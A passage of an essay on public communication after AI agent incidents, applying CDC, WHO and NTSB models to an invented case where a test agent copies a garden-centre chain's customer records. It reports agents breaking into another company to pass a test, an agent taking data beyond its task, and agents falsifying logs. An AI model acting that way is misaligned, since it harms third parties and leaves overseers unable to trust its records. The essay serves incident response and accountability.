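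Rejecting the comparison may reinforce it. The linguist George Lakoff argued in *Don't Think of an Elephant!* (2004) that denying a frame has this effect because people have to picture the thing to understand the denial. His example is Richard Nixon, who said on television that he was not a crook and made people think of him as one. An experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1981) gives this some support. People tended to think worse of a politician after reading a headline that denied he was linked to the Mafia than after reading a neutral one, although an outright accusation did more damage.

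Research on corrections is more encouraging. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2017 that a correction worked better when it repeated the false claim than when it avoided mentioning it. In 2020 Ecker and others found little sign that corrections spread a false claim to people who hadn't already heard it. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because Nixon and the Mafia headline only denied a claim and offered nothing in its place. None of these experiments involved AI or films, but they suggest that a spokesperson needn't avoid saying "Terminator" when a reporter has just said it. Young and Carpenter also found that reminding Americans of the films had little effect on most of them.

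Another problem with answering "This isn't *The Terminator*" is that it is true of every AI incident short of a war against humanity, so it doesn't help people judge how serious this one is. It also makes anyone who is worried sound foolish, including people worried because the company failed to notice a break-in for a week.

A company can leave the comparison out of a written statement, since nobody has raised it, but a spokesperson who ignores a direct question at a press conference will look evasive. The spokesperson can instead answer the worry behind the question, usually whether the machine meant to hurt people and whether it is still running. After the Hugging Face attack, an accurate reply would have been: "We've found no sign that the agents were trying to hurt anyone. They were trying to pass a test, and they broke into another company to do it. We should have stopped them sooner."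 On the first day, before anyone had read the agents' records, the spokesperson would have had to say that the company didn't yet know what the agents were trying to do.

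## What should the first statement, the updates and the final report say?

A company has to publish something, often within a day, even if it can't yet say what its agent was trying to do. Health agencies and accident investigators face this problem so often that they have written instructions for it. An invented case helps show which of those instructions suit an AI company.

Tarnside, an AI developer, is testing an agent on a programming task. On Thursday 4 March the agent copies 12,000 customer records from Pellow, a chain of garden centres that has nothing to do with the test. An engineer at Tarnside finds the copied records on Monday 8 March, and nobody knows why the agent took them.

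### Three official models

*CERC* (2018) is a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for anyone who speaks for an organisation during a public health emergency. Its introduction lists six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The first two can conflict, but CDC's solution is that an accurate statement can include what the organisation doesn't know and what it is doing to find out. CDC also distinguishes hazard, the damage an event does, from outrage, the emotion it causes, and asks communicators to keep outrage in proportion to hazard, which would avoid both over-alarm and false reassurance.

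Much of the manual is about preparation, such as testing draft messages on the people who will read them and deciding who must approve a statement. If Tarnside had chosen its approvers in January, it wouldn't have to spend Monday trying to reach a lawyer who is on holiday. But CDC defines crisis communication as a response to an emergency "beyond an organization's control". Tarnside built the agent and ran the test, so it also has to account for its own conduct, which none of the six principles covers directly.

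In its guidance on disease outbreaks, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2005) advises officials to announce an outbreak early, because people are more likely to overestimate a risk if officials withhold information. In WHO's view, having few cases or little information is not enough reason to wait, but officials should tell the public that the early facts may change. If they must keep something secret, they should say so and explain why. WHO also advises them to correct mistaken beliefs openly instead of ignoring or ridiculing them, which supports giving a straight answer to a reporter who asks about Skynet.

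The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes and other major transport accidents, releases facts about an accident long before it gives a cause. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, it tries to brief reporters once a day at the scene of a major accident, without analysing the facts. About a month later it publishes a preliminary report, which also gives no cause. It later opens a public file of interview transcripts, laboratory reports and other evidence. It gives the probable cause in the final report, one to two years after the accident, but it can issue urgent safety recommendations at any time.

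The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer usually help gather the facts, and in return they accept limits on what they can say. NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) advises that they can generally say anything they could have said the day before the accident. An airline may give the date of an aircraft's last major inspection, but it may not announce that the aircraft had no maintenance problems relevant to the crash, because that is for the investigators to judge. Under the same rule, Tarnside could say how many people normally supervise a test, but not that its supervision was adequate.

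### How well have the models been tested?

No experiment has shown that any of the three models leaves the public better informed. *A Failure to Communicate?* compared American messages about COVID-19 with CDC's six principles and found that officials had applied them unevenly. This is better evidence of how officials behaved than of whether the principles work. A systematic review, *Being First, Being Right, and Being Credible Since 2002* (2021), notes the criticism that CDC's model is too disjointed to guide research. *A Systematic Review Of Literature On Effectiveness Of Training* (Miller, Sellnow and colleagues, 2017) rated the certainty of findings on emergency communication training as moderate at best, because most of the studies lacked rigour.

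WHO examined the evidence for its advice more thoroughly, commissioning reviews on 12 questions for its 2017 guideline, *Communicating risk in public health emergencies*. The guideline strongly recommends telling people what is known and unknown, a recommendation based on moderate-quality evidence. WHO found no evidence on which methods best show whether a message is working. In *Researching communication and communicating research in Health EDRM*, Humphrey, Robinson and colleagues note that even the strongest recommendations rest on evidence no better than moderate. They explain that researchers can seldom withhold a warning from a randomly chosen group during a disaster, and can't easily separate a message's effect from everything else that influences people.

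*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a study by the research institute RAND, is the main outside evaluation of the NTSB's model, but it covers investigations, not public understanding. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues found that working with airlines and manufacturers succeeds under most circumstances despite their conflicts of interest, but criticised the board's poor control of information.

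The crash of Air India flight 171 shows that a preliminary report can mislead people even when it gives only facts and names no cause. The plane crashed in June 2025 after leaving Ahmedabad for London. A month later, India's investigators published a preliminary report that paraphrased one exchange from the cockpit, in which one pilot asked the other "why did he cutoff" and the other replied that he had not. According to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, the conversation mentioned neither fuel nor switches, but commentators around the world took it to mean that a pilot had cut off the fuel. DW reported that Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, called such coverage "premature and speculative". India's Supreme Court called the selective release of the report "irresponsible", according to Telangana Today. In September 2026 the aviation minister was still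 promising the final report soon, according to IANS's *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026).

Tarnside could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the agent's log contains the line "no one will need to know". If Tarnside published only that line, many people would conclude that the agent was hiding a theft, although it might have been writing about a temporary file. Tarnside should withhold the line until it can publish the surrounding text with it.

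### Monday's statement

Tarnside could publish this on Monday afternoon:

> **Our AI agent copied 12,000 customer records from Pellow**
>
> On Thursday 4 March, during a test, an AI agent run by Tarnside copied the records of 12,000 Pellow customers. One of our engineers noticed the copied records this morning. We stopped the test at 9.40, and the agent is no longer running. We told Pellow at 10.15. The records contain names, home addresses, email addresses and past orders. They do not contain phone numbers, passwords or card details. We don't yet know why the agent took the records, whether it sent them to anyone else, or whether it took data from other companies. We are checking its activity logs, and what we know may change. Pellow customers should be wary of emails that mention their orders. By 6 p.m. tomorrow, Pellow will email everyone affected, without links or requests for payment.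 Nobody else needs to do anything today. Our testing team was responsible for supervising the agent but did not notice the copying for four days. The model is not available to the public. We will publish an update here at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, even if we have no answers yet.

An alarming version might read:

> **Rogue AI escapes test and steals 12,000 identities**
>
> One of the most powerful AI models ever built broke out of our laboratory, evaded detection for four days and stole the identities of 12,000 people. We are racing to find out what it wanted. This is a glimpse of the danger that humanity will soon face.

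And a soothing one:

> **Tarnside and Pellow work together on data security**
>
> During routine testing, a research system accessed a limited amount of Pellow data. The issue was quickly identified and contained. We have no evidence that any information was misused. Customers do not need to take any action.

Tarnside's first headline names the agent, its owner, the damage and the victim, so a journalist can copy it without misleading anyone. A soothing headline hides the incident, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

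"Evaded detection" implies that the agent was hiding, when Tarnside knows only that its staff didn't notice. If the agent turns out to have misread an instruction, a correction may not fully remove the idea of a cunning thief. "Identities" also exaggerates what was in the file. The sentence about humanity would probably do more harm than the word "rogue", since warnings of catastrophe changed opinions in the experiments more than humanlike verbs did.

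The soothing version makes one false claim, that four days is quick. "No evidence that any information was misused" is true only because Tarnside has barely started looking. That statement is as hard to disprove as Metropolitan Edison's "cooling according to design". The advice to do nothing could also cost a customer money if she trusts a fraudulent email about her last order.

In the fuller statement, Tarnside lists three specific things it doesn't know and says how it is looking for answers. This may reduce trust in it less than a vague remark about uncertainty would, and customers can see which questions are open. The detail about the engineer may also help, as a similar detail did for the fictional politician Brian Wallace.

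Telling customers to watch for suspicious emails follows the CDC's principle of promoting action. The statement tells everyone else that they have nothing to do "today", because Tarnside can't promise more until it knows whether the agent took data from other companies.

The sentence about supervision addresses the more common worry, which is about the people behind an AI rather than the machine. Tarnside's lawyers will probably want to remove it, but without it people could reasonably assume that the agent couldn't be supervised, when in fact nobody was paying attention.

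Before publishing, Tarnside could spend half an hour showing the draft to ten people who don't work in AI and asking them what happened, whether it is over and what a Pellow customer should do. If three of them answer that the AI escaped, or that nothing was taken, the draft needs more work, even if every sentence is accurate.

### Wednesday's correction

On Tuesday night, Pellow discovers that Monday's statement contained a mistake. Tarnside's next update could begin with it:

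> **Correction: some of the records include phone numbers.** On Monday we said that the copied records did not include phone numbers. That was wrong. About 3,100 of the 12,000 do. We had checked only 200 records, all from customers who joined before Pellow began asking for phone numbers, and we should have said so. Pellow has now checked every record. The agent has not taken anything more since Monday. Pellow emailed the 3,100 customers this morning. It is not phoning anyone about this incident, so please hang up if someone calls you about it and claims to be from Pellow. Our network records for all four days show no transfer of the file outside Tarnside, and Pellow's engineers are now checking those network records themselves. We still don't know why the agent copied the file. The instructions we gave it do not mention Pellow. We have added this correction to the top of Monday's statement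 and will publish the next update at 5 p.m. on Monday 15 March.

Tarnside replaces the wrong fact with the right one and explains how it made the mistake. Research suggests this is more effective than a retraction alone. Tarnside also makes clear that its knowledge changed, not the size of the theft. Japan's government had to make the same distinction when it raised the severity rating of the Fukushima accident.

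A correction on Tarnside's website won't reach everyone who read about the incident on Monday. Pellow can email its customers, and Tarnside should send the corrected text to every journalist who received the original.

Tarnside could have avoided the error by writing on Monday that the first 200 records it checked contained no phone numbers. Any early fact is better stated this way, because readers can see how much has been checked. Delaying the whole statement until Pellow had read all 12,000 records would have been worse, since customers would have spent two days unaware that a stranger might have their addresses.

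### Who speaks, who rates and who explains

No single organisation can credibly answer every question about the incident. The work could divide like this:

| Question | Who should answer | When |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and is it over? | Tarnside | The same day |
| Am I affected, and what should I do? | Pellow, with Tarnside's help | Within a day or two |
| How serious is it? | The regulator | Provisionally within days, then again after the investigation |
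| Why did it happen? | An independent investigator | When the evidence supports an answer |

Tarnside speaks first because it found the file. If Pellow had noticed the intrusion first, it should have done as Hugging Face did and spoken first, without waiting to learn whose agent was responsible.

The regulator should rate the incident, because Tarnside would benefit from a low rating. The regulator could rate the harm and the warning separately, and give a range while the facts are uncertain. Until there is an official scale, all Tarnside can do is publish the facts needed for a rating and avoid calling the incident "minor". The regulator should also warn other companies that use the same model or software.

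The cause is the hardest question to answer impartially. An investigator needs Tarnside's engineers to explain the logs, but those engineers may have designed the faulty test. The NTSB lets companies help gather the facts, but analyses them and determines the cause alone. An AI investigator would need similar independence, and the power to demand records and publish without Tarnside's permission. METR and Redwood had neither power when they investigated OpenAI. If someone at Tarnside had deliberately told the agent to steal the records, the police should take over. The police or the FBI do this when a transport disaster turns out to be a crime, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

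The NTSB also requires that it alone speak officially for the investigation, and a company that releases findings without permission risks being excluded. Tarnside shouldn't copy this rule without also ensuring that the public gets independent information. The NTSB can ask companies to keep quiet because it briefs the public in their place and later releases its evidence. If Tarnside silenced its own staff and Pellow's before any investigator started work, people would have only Tarnside's account. Once an investigator takes over, Tarnside should stop commenting on the cause but keep telling customers what to do.

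WHO also recommends letting prominent critics watch decisions being made, and even take part, because people then have to take less on trust. Few companies would welcome this, but Tarnside could invite a security researcher who has criticised it to attend the meetings where it decides what to publish.

### What belongs in the final report

The NTSB aims to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. By then Tarnside would probably have replaced the model, so an AI investigator should publish safety recommendations as soon as the evidence supports them and aim for a final report within months. The report should include:

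- A timeline that starts with the first sign of trouble anyone at Tarnside could have noticed, even if it came weeks before the copying.
- The exact instructions and permissions the agent had, and the names of the teams that approved them.
- How investigators counted the records and established where the copies went.
- The most likely cause, the evidence for it, and the explanations that investigators considered and rejected.
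- How often the agent copies outside data when investigators repeat the test in a sealed copy of the original environment.
- Every earlier public statement that turned out to be wrong or incomplete, next to the corrected version.
- What Tarnside has changed, who tested the changes, and what remains unfixed.

Outsiders also need a way to check the evidence. On the first day, Tarnside could publish a cryptographic hash of the agent's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the files. It could release the logs later, without customers' details, and let an investigator compare the originals with the code. This would prove only that nobody had changed the logs since Monday. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified logs, and this agent might have done the same on Thursday, so investigators should also compare the logs with Pellow's server records, which the agent may not have been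 able to alter.

The investigators should describe the limits of their access near the beginning of the report. They should say which dates and documents they could examine, whom they interviewed, who paid them, and whether Tarnside could remove anything. If they saw only the logs from 4 to 8 March, they can't say whether the agent had done the same thing in February.

### When disclosure conflicts with other duties

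Suppose the agent got into Pellow's system through a flaw in shop software that hundreds of other companies use. If Tarnside describes the flaw on Monday, criminals can use it before those companies repair their systems, but if it keeps quiet, the companies won't know to look for intruders. Tarnside should tell the software's maker and the relevant security agency at once, and help them warn the companies privately. In its public statement, it can say that it is withholding the technical details of how the agent got in until a repair is available, and give a date for reviewing that decision. WHO found that people usually accept such limits when officials announce and justify them.

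Lawsuits are harder to plan for. Pellow's lawyers could quote Tarnside's sentence about supervision in court, and OpenAI's experience with California gives other companies reason to worry. Tarnside can lower the risk by stating facts without drawing legal conclusions. For example, it can say that it did not notice the copying for four days and let a court decide whether that was negligent. Leaving the fact out would protect Tarnside only briefly, because Pellow could probably obtain the test records once it sued.

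The NTSB has more protection from this problem. Its investigations are not meant to determine liability or blame, as NAAA's *NTSB Investigation Process* explains, and American law bars the board's final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board also keeps lawyers out of its nightly progress meetings. Someone investigating an AI incident has no such protection. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers, which can help keep the findings confidential, but the public may then never see them. Tarnside should agree in writing, before the work starts, that the investigator can publish the findings.

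If Tarnside's shares trade on an American stock exchange, it also has duties to investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A separate rule prevents the company from privately telling favoured investors first. Neither rule is a reason to keep customers waiting, because Tarnside can file Monday's statement with the regulator when it publishes it, and can ban staff who already know about the incident from trading its shares. The filing shouldn't replace the statement, since few people who buy plants from Pellow read stock-market filings.

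Customers' privacy can conflict with disclosure, even though disclosure is partly for their benefit. Tarnside has to name Pellow, or the customers of every garden centre will wonder whether the agent took their details. But it should call Pellow first, so that shop staff don't hear about the incident from worried customers. Published logs must not contain anyone's address, and the public doesn't need the name of the engineer on duty. The NTSB doesn't release the names of people involved in accidents either.

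The copied file creates a more awkward conflict, because many customers will want Tarnside to delete it immediately, but investigators need it to establish what the agent took. If Tarnside had deleted it on Monday, Pellow might never have discovered the 3,100 phone numbers. Tarnside could give the investigator a single encrypted copy, delete its own, and tell customers when the investigator will destroy the remaining copy.
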